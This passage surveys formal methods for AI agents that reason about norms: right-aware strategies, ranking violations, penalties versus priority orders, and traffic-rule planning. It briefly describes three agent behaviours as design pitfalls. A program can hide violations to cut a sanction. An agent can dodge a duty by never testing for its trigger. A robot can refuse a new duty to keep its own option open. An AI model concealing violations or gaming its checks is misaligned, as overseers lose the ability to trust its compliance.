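- If he becomes insolvent after receiving the instruction but before selling, he loses the power but can still physically sell the goods.
- If the creditor then seizes them, the broker still has a duty to sell goods he no longer has.

They call a power or duty "ungrounded" if its holder has no way left to carry it out. The program that deleted Avery's test result would have an ungrounded duty if he then asked for the result. Dong and colleagues' axiom rules that situation out, but Marino and colleagues' model can represent it and flag it at the design stage. This suggests an additional check for someone planning to use a power. Before counting on the duty that a request will create, Avery should find out whether the doctor will still be able to fulfil it.

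The model has its own gaps. Its duties specify who must act but not to whom the action is owed. Its rules also take effect even when the person acting lacks the necessary power. For example, if the insolvent broker sells the goods anyway, his duty to sell ends just as it would after a valid sale.

The standard for being grounded is also lenient, since the holder only has to be able to carry out the power or duty in some possible future, even one that depends on everyone else cooperating. An agent that has to rely on a right may need a guarantee that holds whatever the others do.

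### Rights as options to keep open

*Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* (Zhu and De Giacomo, 2022) offers a guarantee of that kind but defines a right differently. In the paper, a duty is a task the agent must complete, and a right is an optional task it must remain able to complete while carrying out the duty. For example, a cleaning robot has a duty to clean a room and a right to recharge its battery.

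They write both tasks in linear temporal logic on finite traces, which describes finite sequences of events using operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The agent follows a strategy, which chooses its next action in the light of everything the environment has done so far. A strategy is "right-aware" if it meets two conditions:

1. It fulfils the duty whatever the environment does, within stated limits.
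2. At every point until the duty is done, including the moment of completion, the agent could switch to another strategy that is certain to fulfil both the duty and the right.

The robot works in a circular hallway and can reach the room from either direction. One route passes the charging station and leaves enough charge to return there after cleaning, while the other does not. Both strategies fulfil the duty, but only the first is right-aware.

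Zhu and De Giacomo find such a strategy by treating the problem as a game between the agent and the environment. They translate the duty and the right into automata, machines that track progress on each task, and combine these with a model of the environment. The algorithm then computes a winning region, the set of states from which the agent can complete both tasks whatever the environment does.

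The algorithm works backwards from the set of states in which both tasks are complete. It repeatedly adds every state from which the agent, whatever the environment does next, has a response that leads into the set, until there are no more states to add. If the final set does not include the starting state, no right-aware strategy exists. If it does, the algorithm searches for a way to complete the duty without ever leaving the set. The backward computation also provides a strategy for completing both tasks, which the agent can store so that it can use its right at any time without planning again.

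Deciding whether a right-aware strategy exists is 2EXPTIME-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems solvable in double exponential time, so the time needed can grow as fast as, for example, 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the formulas. This expression is about 4 billion for n = 5 and about 18 billion billion for n = 6. Adding rights does not put the problem in a harder class, because the same problem without rights is also 2EXPTIME-complete and already too hard to solve for long formulas in the worst case. Most of the computation goes into translating the formulas into automata, and solving the game afterwards takes time proportional to its size.

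### Getting back to the charger

An example shows how the winning region works. A robot starts in room 0 of a corridor, next to its charger and with a full battery. It has a duty to do a job in room 3. Each move to an adjacent room uses one unit of charge, and the job uses none. The robot has a right to return to room 0 after the job and recharge, and nothing else in the corridor can interfere.

The robot needs three units to get back from room 3 after the job, so it must arrive there with at least three. It therefore needs at least four in room 2, five in room 1 and six in room 0.

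| Room on the way out | Charge needed to do the job and return | Charge left with capacity 5 | Charge left with capacity 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

With a capacity of 6, the robot stays in the winning region throughout and keeps its right. With a capacity of 5, it can still do the job, but it would run out of charge in room 1 on the way back. Its starting state is outside the region, and returning to the charger partway doesn't help because it can never leave room 0 with more than five units. A planner that checks only the duty would accept the plan with either capacity.

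The guarantee covers the worst case. If someone could block the corridor once and make the robot use one extra unit, the robot would need a capacity of 7, even if this hardly ever happened.

The builder also has to word the right carefully. If it were only a right to recharge at some time after leaving room 0, a robot with a capacity of 5 could step into room 1, go back, recharge and then walk to room 3. It would have used its right and would still be stranded. A robot that started with a full battery would immediately satisfy Zhu and De Giacomo's formula, "eventually the battery is full".

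### Whose right is it?

In the charging example, the robot's right is closest to a privilege combined with the ability to use it. It is not a claim-right, because nobody in the example has a duty to the robot. Zhu and De Giacomo leave the exact connection with deontic logic for later work.

The difference matters when a new duty arrives. In one example, the robot is on its way to clean room A when someone tells it to clean room B as well. Cleaning both would leave it with too little charge to reach the charger, so it refuses the new duty. Refusing may be sensible for a cleaning request, but it would be a poor response to a legal duty, which does not normally lapse just because fulfilling it would take away someone's option. The method treats keeping the right as a strict requirement, so a builder who wants some duties to override it has to remove the right from the problem when one of those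 duties arrives.

The method may be more useful for protecting other people's rights. In the earlier example, a program doing the doctor's job would delete Avery's result to free up storage. Suppose freeing storage is its duty and informing Avery is the optional task. Once it had deleted the only copy, it would have no strategy left for informing him, so the deletion would take it out of the winning region. A right-aware strategy would delete something else or make a copy first, whereas the optimality condition, as we saw, allows the deletion. In Hohfeld's terms, the optional task represents the program's liability, because Avery can make the task obligatory by asking, and the program has to be ready for that.

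This protection lasts only until the program has completed its own duty. If Avery might ask at any time in the next year, the builder has to make keeping the result for a year part of that duty.

Avery could use the same method for his own plan, treating the doctor as part of the environment. He can keep open the option of asking, but he cannot guarantee an answer if the model allows the doctor to ignore him. The builder could add the assumption that she always answers at the next moment after a request. Zhu and De Giacomo's method accepts this assumption because it is a safety property, meaning that a finite record of events can show it to be false. It would not accept the assumption that she eventually answers, because she might still do so however long Avery had waited. He can therefore build a duty with a deadline into his plan. If the deadline passes without an answer, the assumption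 has failed, and he needs a plan for what to do after the breach.

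## Ranking plans when norms are conditional or already broken

Once the doctor has ignored Avery's request, a yes-or-no test for violations doesn't distinguish a late answer from continued silence. The builder can restart the test after the breach, but that doesn't help an agent that only foresees one. Suppose a household robot has to reach a fuse box behind an antique vase, but one of its rules is to leave the vase alone. Every plan that reaches the fuse box breaks this rule, so the optimality condition rejects them all and gives the robot no reason to slide the vase aside gently instead of shoving it.

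Ranking plans from better to worse puts a lawful plan first if one exists, and otherwise lets the agent take the least bad plan. A ranking also lets the agent use norms like "if you move the vase, move it gently", which matter only when the agent is breaking another norm.

### From rules to ranks

*Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus* (Claßen and Delgrande, 2020) computes such a ranking from the norms themselves. The situation calculus is a logical language for describing how actions change the world, and a "situation" is the history of actions done so far. Norms are rules of the form δ ⇒ γ, which means "if the agent is committed to doing δ, it ought to do γ". Each side can describe one action, a choice of actions, or anything other than a given action. Actions can have aspects, such as "gently". Moving the vase gently is a special case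 of moving the vase and normally has the same physical effects, so the aspect matters only to the norms.

A footnote in their paper suggests the vase as a harmless substitute for Forrester's gentle murder, which has the same structure. There are two rules:

- **Leave it:** whatever you do, don't move the vase.
- **Gently:** if you move the vase, move it gently.

The method sorts these rules into levels. A rule is exceptional in a set of rules if the agent cannot meet the rule's condition and also comply with the whole set.

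1. The set R₀ contains both rules. To comply with both, the robot must not move the vase. It then cannot meet the condition of Gently, so Gently is exceptional. Leave it has no condition to meet, and the robot has plenty of other things to do, so Leave it is not exceptional.
2. The set R₁ keeps only the exceptional rule, Gently. The robot can move the vase and comply with R₁ by moving it gently, so Gently is not exceptional in R₁.
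3. The set R₂ is therefore empty, and every action complies with it.

The rank of an action is the lowest number i for which the action complies with every rule in Rᵢ.

| Action | Complies with R₀ | Complies with R₁ | Complies with R₂ | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the vase alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Move it gently | No | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Move it roughly | No | No | Yes | 2 |

The program derives that a rough move is worse than a gentle one without being given that ranking. In Forrester's case, the same steps give 0 for not murdering, 1 for murdering gently and 2 for murdering in any other way. This avoids the contradiction that arises in standard deontic logic, because the rule about gentleness only ranks murders against each other.

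Claßen and Delgrande treat the rules as general principles and derive from the ranking what the agent ought to do all things considered. By their definition, γ is obligatory given δ if the outcomes of γ are exactly the best outcomes of δ. So if the robot is going to move the vase, the robot is obliged to move it gently. An action is permitted if all its outcomes are among the best.

The word "exactly" makes this definition stricter than the usual one, under which something is obligatory if it holds in all the best outcomes. The stricter definition also resolves the problem of Ross's letter. If mailing is the only best option, then mailing is obligatory, but "mail or burn" is neither obligatory nor permitted, because it includes an option that is not among the best.

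### A score for an ordinary planner

Most planners know nothing about exceptional rules. Claßen and Delgrande therefore do the ranking in advance and write the result into the planner's description of actions, as a number that grows with each bad act. They call the number "ideal", although higher values are worse:

ideal(S₀) = 0

ideal(do(a, s)) = ideal(s) + bad(a, s)

Here S₀ is the initial situation and do(a, s) is the situation after doing a in s. In the vase case, bad(a, s) is 2 for a rough move, 1 for a gentle move and 0 for everything else. Many planners can search for the plan with the lowest final score. The score never falls, which reflects the view that an agent cannot undo a bad act.

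They prove that the compiled score equals the total of the ranks if the ranking does not depend on the situation and the domain description settles which rules are exceptional. Rules that mention only actions and their aspects meet both conditions. A rule such as "don't move the vase while someone is in the room" mentions a changing fact, so their guarantee does not cover it. They also leave out the preconditions of actions for simplicity, and consider only one agent.

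### Chisholm's neighbours

Chisholm's case needs rules about order, because Jones tells his neighbours before he goes. Claßen and Delgrande add two kinds of rule, "if you do δ, do γ immediately afterwards" and "if you do δ, do γ immediately before". They then write Jones's duties as follows:

- **Help:** after any action, help the neighbours.
- **Tell:** if you help, tell them immediately before.
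- **Keep quiet:** if you don't help, don't tell them immediately before.

The only pair of actions that complies with all three rules is telling and then helping. Jones cannot comply with all three if he fails to help, so Keep quiet is exceptional and is the only rule in R₁. A pair complies with R₁ if Jones helps or has not told. R₂ is empty.

| First action | Second action | Rules broken | Rank |
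|---|---|---|---|
| Tell | Help | None | 0 |
| Something else | Help | Tell | 1 |
| Something else | Something else | Help | 1 |
| Tell | Something else | Help and Keep quiet | 2 |

This approach handles the order of events that the single violation constant could not. The rules are consistent, and none is redundant. If Jones is not going to help, he is obligated not to tell. By contrast, *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026), another treatment of norms in the situation calculus, removes the rankings to keep the formalism simple. It relies on the semantics of standard deontic logic, the logic Chisholm's case was meant to challenge.

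But helping unannounced and not helping at all share rank 1. The method places Help and Tell on the same level, so it can't represent that helping matters more than phoning. If Jones has forgotten to phone, helping and staying at home are equally good, so by the definition of obligation he no longer has to help, a conclusion few people would accept.

The compiled score also depends on the length of the plan, which can distort the ranking. In the formula that Claßen and Delgrande give for this case, an action adds 0 if Jones has just told his neighbours and now helps, 1 if he has not just told them, and 2 if he has just told them and now does something else. The first action in a plan always adds 1, because Jones can't have told them just before it. Telling and helping therefore scores 1, the two middle plans score 2, and telling without helping scores 3. This order is right, but an empty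 plan scores 0 and beats them all. Longer plans also do worse, because "after any action, help" applies again at every step. The builder has to compare plans of equal length, or the planner may select the empty plan.

Rules with a specific trigger avoid most of this. For Avery's doctor, one could write "after Avery asks, inform him" and "after you ignore him, inform him". Leaving aside the request, which is the same in every plan, a prompt answer scores 0, ignoring him and then answering scores 1, and ignoring him and then doing something else scores 2. Unlike the yes-or-no test, this ranking separates an answer that is one step late from no answer. But each rule covers only the next action, so an answer that is two steps late scores 2, the same as no answer.

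### What the numbers mean

The ranks 0, 1 and 2 in the vase case indicate that a rough move is worse than a gentle one, but not how much worse. The numbers 0, 1 and 10 would have worked equally well as ranks, yet the score adds them up. A robot that slides the vase aside gently, changes the fuse and slides the vase back gently scores 2, the same as one that shoves the vase aside and leaves it there. If the job takes three gentle moves, the planner will prefer one rough move.

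Claßen and Delgrande present the sum as one simple option among many. Something like it is needed, since a plan with ten breaches should not count the same as a plan with one. But a rank measures how far down a sequence of fallback rules the agent has gone, which has little to do with how serious the breach is. If one adds "don't slam the library door" to the rules about murder, slamming the door and committing a gentle murder both have rank 1.

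*A Preference-Based Approach to Defeasible Deontic Inference* (Delgrande, 2020) offers two ways for the builder to supply the missing information. The first is to give each rule a weight and add up the weights of the rules broken. In Delgrande's example, eating with one's hands and leaving the napkin off one's lap have weight 1 each, and insulting the host's choice of wine has weight 4, so it is better to commit both lesser offences than to insult the wine. If insulting the wine had weight 2, the two options would be equally bad. The second way is to put rules on different levels, so that no number of breaches at a lower level outweighs one at a higher level. Delgrande's example of a higher-level rule is the one against killing people. The builder can also combine the two methods by using weights within each level.

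The builder can resolve Chisholm's case by giving Help a weight of 3 and the other two rules a weight of 1 each. Helping unannounced then carries a penalty of 1, staying at home without announcing a visit carries 3, and announcing a visit but staying at home carries 4. Jones therefore has to help even if he forgot to phone. In the vase case, any positive weights rank a gentle move above a rough one, because a rough move breaks both rules and a gentle one breaks only the first.

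Norms need levels when a plan can breach them repeatedly. The answer-set solvers that Hatschka and colleagues use accept both a weight and a level for each norm, and minimise the total weight of breaches at the highest level first. If Gently is on a higher level than Leave it, the robot first minimises rough moves and only then the number of moves, so it prefers a hundred gentle moves to one rough one. That may be too cautious for some vases, but it is better to choose this priority deliberately than to let it follow by accident from the weights.

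### Exceptions that look like breaches

Another fault appears when a rule has an exception. Claßen and Delgrande use an example adapted from the philosopher John Horty. When eating, one ought not to use one's hands, but when eating pizza, one ought to. The agent can comply with both rules only by not eating pizza, since any way of eating it breaks one of them. The pizza rule is therefore exceptional, and pizza eaten correctly has rank 1.

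| Meal | Rank by Claßen and Delgrande's definitions | Rules broken, on Delgrande's account |
|---|---|---|
| Steak with cutlery, or no meal | 0 | None |
| Pizza with the hands | 1 | None |
| Steak with the hands | 1 | The general rule |
| Pizza with cutlery | 2 | The pizza rule |

Claßen and Delgrande acknowledge the result that in general one ought not to eat pizza. The problem is slightly worse than they say. They list eating steak with the hands at rank 2, but it complies with R₁, which contains only the pizza rule, so their definitions put it at rank 1. This is the same rank as eating pizza properly.

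They borrowed the procedure from research on what is normally the case, where the conclusion would be harmless. If people normally don't eat with their hands, but people eating pizza normally do, it is reasonable to infer that people normally aren't eating pizza. Parent (2026) calls the corresponding inference about duties "the fallacy of the prohibited exception" in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*.

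Delgrande avoids it by not counting a breach of a general rule when a more specific, conflicting rule applies. Eating pizza with the hands then breaks no rule. He ranks one situation above another if it breaks only some of the rules that the other breaks. If each breaks a rule that the other doesn't, the two are incomparable. In Chisholm's case, without weights, this makes helping unannounced and silently staying at home incomparable instead of tied, so the agent still gets no guidance.

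Claßen and Delgrande suggest moving to this kind of ranking in future work, but a builder who does so needs to check how it handles the vase. "Move it gently" conflicts with "don't move it" and has a more specific condition, so Delgrande's test would count it as an exception, and moving the vase gently would break no rule. Delgrande avoids this in his own version of the murder case by writing the second duty as "be gentle", which doesn't by itself conflict with "don't murder". Parent uses a further condition that doesn't depend on the wording. A rule can override a more general one only if the agent could meet its condition and still do what the general rule requires. The pizza rule may therefore be an exception, since one can eat pizza without using one's hands. Gently is a fallback, because moving the vase at all breaks the rule against moving it, and a gentle move still counts as a violation.

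Parent also points out a drawback of Delgrande's repair, using asparagus rather than pizza as his example. The best situations now include some where people eat pizza with their hands, so the general duty not to eat with one's hands no longer follows when the menu is unknown. His own solution ranks situations separately by how good and how normal they are, and judges a duty only by the most normal ones. If we add that people don't normally eat pizza, the general duty returns, and eating pizza is still not forbidden. Losing the general duty matters less for a planner that compares complete plans, because each plan specifies what the agent eats, than for a program that has to report which duties are in force.

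### Obligation as optimal goal satisfaction

*Obligation as Optimal Goal Satisfaction* (Kowalski and Satoh, 2018) reaches similar results without a special logic for norms. It uses abductive logic programming, in which a program looks for assumptions that would make given goals true. The framework consists of beliefs, goals, assumptions that the program may add (including the agent's possible actions), and a preference ordering over the resulting solutions. Every solution must satisfy all the goals. Something is obligatory if it is true in all the best solutions.

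Since people can break norms, a norm can't simply be a hard constraint. Kowalski and Satoh write the less desirable alternative into it. For the vase, following their treatment of Forrester's case, the goals would be:

- The robot doesn't move the vase, or there is a penalty.
- If the robot moves the vase, it moves it gently, or there is a severe penalty.
- The robot doesn't move the vase both gently and roughly.

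Leaving the vase alone satisfies these goals with no penalty, a gentle move brings one penalty, and a rough move brings both penalties. This ranking matches Claßen and Delgrande's. If one adds the fact that the robot moves the vase, a gentle move is the best remaining solution and is therefore obligatory. Kowalski and Satoh also try a version of Forrester's case that replaces the penalties with a plain preference for not killing. It works unless someone kills violently, in which case no solution satisfies the goals. This is a known problem with treating a norm as though nobody could break it.

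The two accounts also give the same ranks in Chisholm's case, including the awkward tie between helping unannounced and silently staying at home. Kowalski and Satoh attach a separate sanction to each of Jones's three duties and prefer solutions with fewer sanctions. Telling and helping brings none, each of the tied plans brings one, and telling and then staying at home brings two. The tie is easier to remove in their account because the preference ordering is separate from the goals. The builder can declare the sanction for not helping worse than the others without changing anything else.

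When Jones stays at home, the best solution left to him correctly implies that he ought not to tell his neighbours, but it also implies that he ought not to go, just because it is now settled that he doesn't. Claßen and Delgrande's definition has the same quirk: given that the robot moves the vase roughly, moving it roughly is "obligatory", since no better option is left. Kowalski and Satoh reply that the agent doesn't have to do anything to make a settled fact true, and that deontic logicians should care less about which obligations follow and more about how to satisfy them. They give the same answer to Ross's paradox. In their approach, "mail or burn" does follow from the duty to mail, but no best solution contains burning the letter. This reply is fair for choosing a plan, but a program that explains to Jones what he ought to do should leave such obligations out.

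The accounts differ most over direct conflicts. Kowalski and Satoh discuss Sartre's young man in occupied France, who ought to join the Resistance and ought to stay with his aged mother. If each failure carries a sanction, there are three solutions, and the two best are to join and to stay, so he is obliged to do one or the other. Claßen and Delgrande's procedure never ranks any action in this case, even one unrelated to the dilemma. No action complies with both rules, so both rules are exceptional in R₀, R₁ is the same set, and so on without end. The builder therefore has to find and resolve every such conflict before ranking anything.

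Kowalski and Satoh's goals can also express more, including deadlines. In one of their examples, an agent must eliminate a threat within three units of time, or escape within five, or else submit. A doctor's late answer could have its own deadline in the same way. Kowalski and Satoh's norms can concern states as well as actions, which some versions of Chisholm's case require. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) mentions one such version, about dogs and warning signs, where considering when the obligations apply doesn't help.

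In return, the builder has to do by hand what Claßen and Delgrande's method does automatically: think of each alternative, name its sanction, mark the exceptions and say which solutions are better. Kowalski and Satoh see separating goals from preferences as a practical advantage, because optimisation programs already work this way. A map-colouring program, for example, must give adjacent countries different colours, with a separate preference for using as few colours as possible. If time runs out, it can return the best map found so far, and a planner could likewise return the least bad plan.

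Both methods still take the agent's task as given. If the robot can reach the fuse box only by shoving the vase, a planner that minimises Claßen and Delgrande's score will shove it, because the planner considers only plans that reach the goal. In Kowalski and Satoh's framework, the builder could add an alternative to the task, as with any other norm, by writing "reach the fuse box, or leave the lights off". The builder would then have to specify whether a dark house is worse than a broken vase.

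## Weighing norm violations against goals

Ranking norm violations against each other doesn't settle how important a goal must be before an agent may break a norm to achieve it. That requires comparing the goal with the norm, for example by deciding whether a dark house is worse than a broken vase.

A builder can forbid every plan that contains a norm violation. Another option is to have the agent rank plans lexicographically, comparing them first by their violations and using its goals only to break ties. The builder can also give each goal a value and each violation a penalty. The agent then chooses the plan with the highest utility, which is the total value of the goals the plan achieves minus the penalties for its violations.

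### One choice under three rules

Suppose a program does the doctor's job, and Avery has asked for his result. Plan A answers him and is worth 6. Plan B ignores him and spends the time on other work, which makes it worth 10 minus a penalty p for the violation. (The numbers are invented.)

A program that subtracts penalties chooses B whenever 10 − p is more than 6, or p is below 4. With a penalty of 10, B is worth 0 and Avery gets his answer. But if the penalty is a fine and the hospital detects only 30% of violations, the expected fine is 0.3 × 10 = 3, so B is worth 7 and the program chooses it. At that detection rate, the fine would have to be more than 13.3 to protect Avery.

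This result depends on what p stands for. If p is a sanction that somebody imposes, a program can reduce it by hiding the violation. If p is the weight the builder gives to the violation itself, the program subtracts the full amount whether or not anyone finds out. Treating p as a weight is safer for an agent that is supposed to comply, while treating it as a sanction is useful mainly for predicting what self-interested people or programs will do.

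Under either a ban or a compliance-first order, the program chooses A, whatever the value of p. The two rules differ if the program owes a second patient a result at the same moment and can answer only one patient. Every plan then breaks a duty, so the ban rules out all of them. A compliance-first program answers one patient, because that breaks one duty instead of two. With penalties, answering one patient is worth 6 − p and ignoring both is worth 10 − 2p, so the program answers one if p is above 4.

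| Rule | One patient, p = 3 | One patient, p = 10 | One patient, p = 10, 30% detected | Two patients, p = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Answer | Answer | Answer | No plan |
| Compliance first | Answer | Answer | Answer | Answer one |
| Penalty | Ignore (7 against 6) | Answer (6 against 0) | Ignore (7 against 6) | Answer one (−4 against −10) |

The ban leaves the program without a plan, so it does nothing and neither patient gets an answer. This breaks two duties, whereas answering either patient would have broken only one.

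### Subtracting violations from the value of goals

Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, developed the penalty approach for agents with several goals. They argue that an agent is sometimes better off breaking a norm, if following it would make an important goal impossible or would mean breaking a more important norm. Their planner therefore considers lawful and unlawful plans together. The utility of a plan π is

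Utility(π) = Σ v(g) − Σ c(n),

where the first sum adds the values of the goals that the plan achieves and the second adds the costs of the norms that it violates.

Each norm specifies a triggering action, the action it requires or forbids, a deadline and a penalty for violation. In one example, an agent plans the response to an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 and organising a camp for survivors is worth 18. For three units of time after detecting a shock, the agent must not build a shelter, and the penalty for each violation is 5. After detecting poison in the water, it must stop the supply within two units, and the penalty for failing to do so is 10. Each new detection triggers the corresponding norm again, so the penalties for repeated violations add up.

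Shams and colleagues wrote the problem in answer set programming, in which the programmer states the conditions a solution must meet and a solver finds the solutions. They present three:

| Plan | Goals achieved | Violations | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hospital | None | 25 |
| 2 | Hospital and camp | Shelter rule, twice | 25 + 18 − 5 − 5 = 33 |
| 3 | Hospital and camp | None | 43 |

The best plan, plan 3, breaks no norm, so a ban on violations would select it too. If plan 3 were unavailable, a ban would select plan 1 and leave the survivors without a camp. The utility formula would instead select plan 2 as long as the penalty for each violation was less than 9, because the two penalties would then total less than the value of the camp.

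The program differs from the written definitions only in leaving out one precondition, that the agent can build a shelter only if no shock has been detected. The agent must evacuate the area before building, and evacuation requires a detected shock. No action makes the shock undetected again, so the written definitions would make the camp impossible.

A more general problem is that the agent chooses whether to check for something. It can avoid the duty to stop supplying poisoned water by never testing the water, and a plan without a test can still score the full 43. The agents in the copyright benchmark that never opened a picture's metadata made the same omission. To prevent it, the builder could make testing a separate duty, or make the duty to stop the supply depend on whether the water is poisoned.

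The agent also cannot give up on all its goals, because Shams and colleagues count a sequence of actions as a plan only if it achieves at least one. If the only available plan achieved a goal worth 18 but involved a violation with a penalty of 100, its utility would be −82, and it would still be optimal. The builder can correct this by allowing a plan that achieves no goals, with a utility of 0 minus the penalties for any duties it leaves undone.

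### Putting values in order

Penalties require a common scale for goals and violations, which a builder may not have. *Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) gives the example of an academic who has agreed to review papers. Missing the deadline for a major conference damages her reputation more than missing one for an informal workshop, but it is hard to say whether it does as much damage as missing two workshop deadlines. A family emergency may matter more than any review.

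Their programming language, N-2APL, therefore requires the programmer only to rank goals and sanctions in a single list. Avoiding a higher-ranked sanction always matters more than achieving any number of lower-ranked goals. If the agent can't do everything in time, it schedules its plans to give priority to the most important goals and duties. Alechina and colleagues also use this strict order because, without it, the agent's deliberation about norms becomes intractable, meaning that the time needed can grow too fast for practical use.

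*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) lets the programmer rank an agent's goals above a minor rule and below a serious one. It expresses the agent's values as formulas in linear temporal logic, such as "it is always the case that nothing dangerous happens", and sorts them into levels of priority. The agent's own goals, which the paper calls desires, form another level. A number called the degree of morality determines where that level goes, and a higher number puts it further down.

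In one example, a robot delivering blood in a hospital finds someone in its way. It can ask the person to move, which delays the delivery, or sound a loud horn, which is annoying and, near the operating theatre, dangerous. Its most important value is never to do anything dangerous, and its second is never to be annoying. Its goal is to reach its destination, preferably without delay.

| Degree of morality | Order of priority | Far from the theatre | Near the theatre |
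|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Safety, politeness, delivery | Ask | Ask |
| 2 | Safety, delivery, politeness | Horn | Ask |
| 1 | Delivery, safety, politeness | Horn | Horn |

Far from the theatre, both plans are safe, so a robot with degree 2 next compares them on delivery. Both reach the destination, but only sounding the horn avoids a delay, so the robot sounds it. Grandi and colleagues suggest degree 2 for an urgent delivery to surgery and degree 3 otherwise. They would rule out degree 1 for this robot because its goals could then override safety.

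An order like this makes decisions easy to explain, since the robot can always point to the level that decided between two plans. Comparing two given plans is fast, but finding out whether a better plan exists is PSPACE-complete, as classical planning is. A computer can solve such problems with a reasonable amount of memory, but no known method is fast in every case.

The weakness is that a plan either satisfies a value or doesn't. Once the robot has sounded its horn, "never be annoying" is false for the whole plan, and sounding the horn ten more times makes the plan no worse. Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that their system is less suited to values that plans satisfy by degrees. With penalties, each further blast could increase the total penalty.

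They also offer two ways to compare plans within a level. The first counts satisfied values, so a plan that satisfies two beats a plan that satisfies one. The second ranks one plan above another only if it satisfies every value the other does and at least one more. If two plans each satisfy a value that the other violates, the second method leaves them incomparable, even when one is much worse at every lower level.

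Other designs put the goal first and use norms to choose how to reach it. *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations* (Meneguzzi, Rodrigues et al., 2015) describes an agent that helps emergency services during a flood. A norm forbids evacuating people into an unsafe area, so the agent looks for a version of its evacuation plan with a different destination. If it cannot otherwise reach its goal, it violates norms selectively, a few at a time. This approach favours workable plans with few violations, but no norm can stop the agent from pursuing its goal.

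### Agent types as orders of priority

These orders correspond to an older way of classifying agents. In the BOID architecture, beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires can each support a different conclusion about what to do, and a priority order determines which one prevails. *Computational Logic Foundations of KGP Agents* (2014) describes several types of agent in these terms:

- A realistic agent puts its beliefs first. If the doctor believes that she has lost the result, she can't go on intending to report it, however strong her duty.
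- A simple-minded agent puts its intentions above its desires and obligations. Having decided to ignore Avery, the doctor does so even when she notices her duty.
- A selfish agent puts desires above obligations. The doctor ignores Avery if she would rather do something else.
- A social agent puts obligations above desires, so the doctor informs him.

An agent can belong to more than one type. If beliefs come first, there are six ways to order the other three components. Obligations outrank desires in three of these orders and rank below them in the other three, and each group includes one order in which intentions outrank both. A doctor who ranks intentions first, then obligations, then desires may be social when she makes up her mind, but unable to change it when a new duty arises. She can respond to Avery's request only if her obligations also outrank her intentions.

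A related family of designs, BIO, has beliefs, intentions and obligations but no separate desires, so its types differ mainly in whether an obligation or a conflicting intention takes priority.

The order in BOID is fixed in advance. According to *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024), social agents in effect treat norms as unbreakable, since they always choose actions that fulfil their obligations. This works as long as they can fulfil every obligation. When the doctor owes two patients an answer at once, putting obligations above desires doesn't help her choose between the patients. The order also treats all obligations alike, so a social agent would sacrifice an important goal to a trivial rule. Grandi and colleagues' robot avoids this because its values have their own levels, and its goals can lie between two of these levels.

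### Penalties in ordinary driving and in emergencies

An agent may need different priorities at different times. Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, built a planner that can switch between priorities and tested it on a simulated car in a small town. Breaking a traffic rule adds one to three penalty points. For example, exceeding a low speed limit adds one point for less than 10 miles per hour over, two for 10 to 19, and three for 20 or more. The planner totals each plan's points and time separately. In normal mode it minimises points first and then time, and in emergency mode it does the reverse.

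On one trip, the two modes lead to very different plans:

| Mode | Plan | Penalty points | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Enters a no-entry street and drives at up to 85 mph | 15 | 30 |
| Normal | Takes a longer lawful route and waits for a stopped school bus | 0 | 67 |

Although violations carry points, the planner does not trade them against time at a fixed rate. In emergency mode it picks the fastest plan regardless of points, and in normal mode it picks the plan with the fewest points, however long it takes. In BOID's terms, switching to emergency mode turns a social agent into a selfish one. If the builder instead counted each point as w units of time, the fast plan would total 30 + 15w and the lawful plan 67, so the car would break the rules only if w were below about 2.5. Tummala and Inclezan suggest another compromise, in which the operator sets a maximum time and the planner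 finds the plan with the fewest points that finishes within that time.

Rules that protect people are an exception. Driving on when pedestrians are crossing or a school bus has stopped carries a 50-point penalty, and the planner rejects any plan that incurs it, even in an emergency. In one scenario, the new planner stops for pedestrians crossing halfway along the route, whereas an earlier planner, in a mode that ignores the rules, drives straight through. In six of the thirteen traffic scenarios, the new planner's emergency plans have more steps than the earlier planner's because the car stops for people.

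A ban on harming people rules out every plan if every option harms someone. For such cases, Tummala and Inclezan would replace the ban with an instruction to minimise harm before anything else. This again puts compliance first, but only for the most serious rules.

Penalties are also useful outside emergencies. The earlier planner counted an action that broke two rules as one non-compliant action, whereas the new one penalizes both violations and records which rules the car broke. It also penalizes extreme speeding more than slight speeding, up to 20 miles per hour over the limit. Beyond that, the penalty stays at three points, so penalties alone would not make the car slow from 85 to 50 in a 25 zone.

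This approach takes longer to compute in some settings. On a map with only fourteen locations, planning took between about 4 and 19 seconds, because the planner also had to choose a speed for each stretch of road. Tummala and Inclezan leave it to experts in ethics and traffic regulation to set the actual penalties.

### When the agent is unsure which norms apply

So far, the agent has known which of its plans break a norm. Engesser and Ciabattoni use their lightweight logic to define a weighted norm problem that allows for uncertainty. The problem consists of facts, the agent's beliefs, the decisions open to it and a set of weighted norms. The agent has to find the decision whose violations have the smallest total weight.

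In the earlier car example, one norm, with weight 1, obliges the car to move right if an emergency vehicle is approaching. Another, with weight 2, forbids it to move right if a cyclist is there. The car knows that an emergency vehicle is approaching but not whether there is a cyclist.

| Decision | Cost if there is no cyclist | Cost if there is a cyclist | Worst case for the car |
|---|---|---|---|
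| Move right | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Stay | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Engesser and Ciabattoni judge each decision by its worst case among the possibilities the agent's beliefs leave open, so staying is best from the car's perspective. If there were in fact no cyclist, moving right would be best. An investigator who knew the road was clear could therefore find that the car broke a norm unnecessarily, even though it made the best decision given its information.

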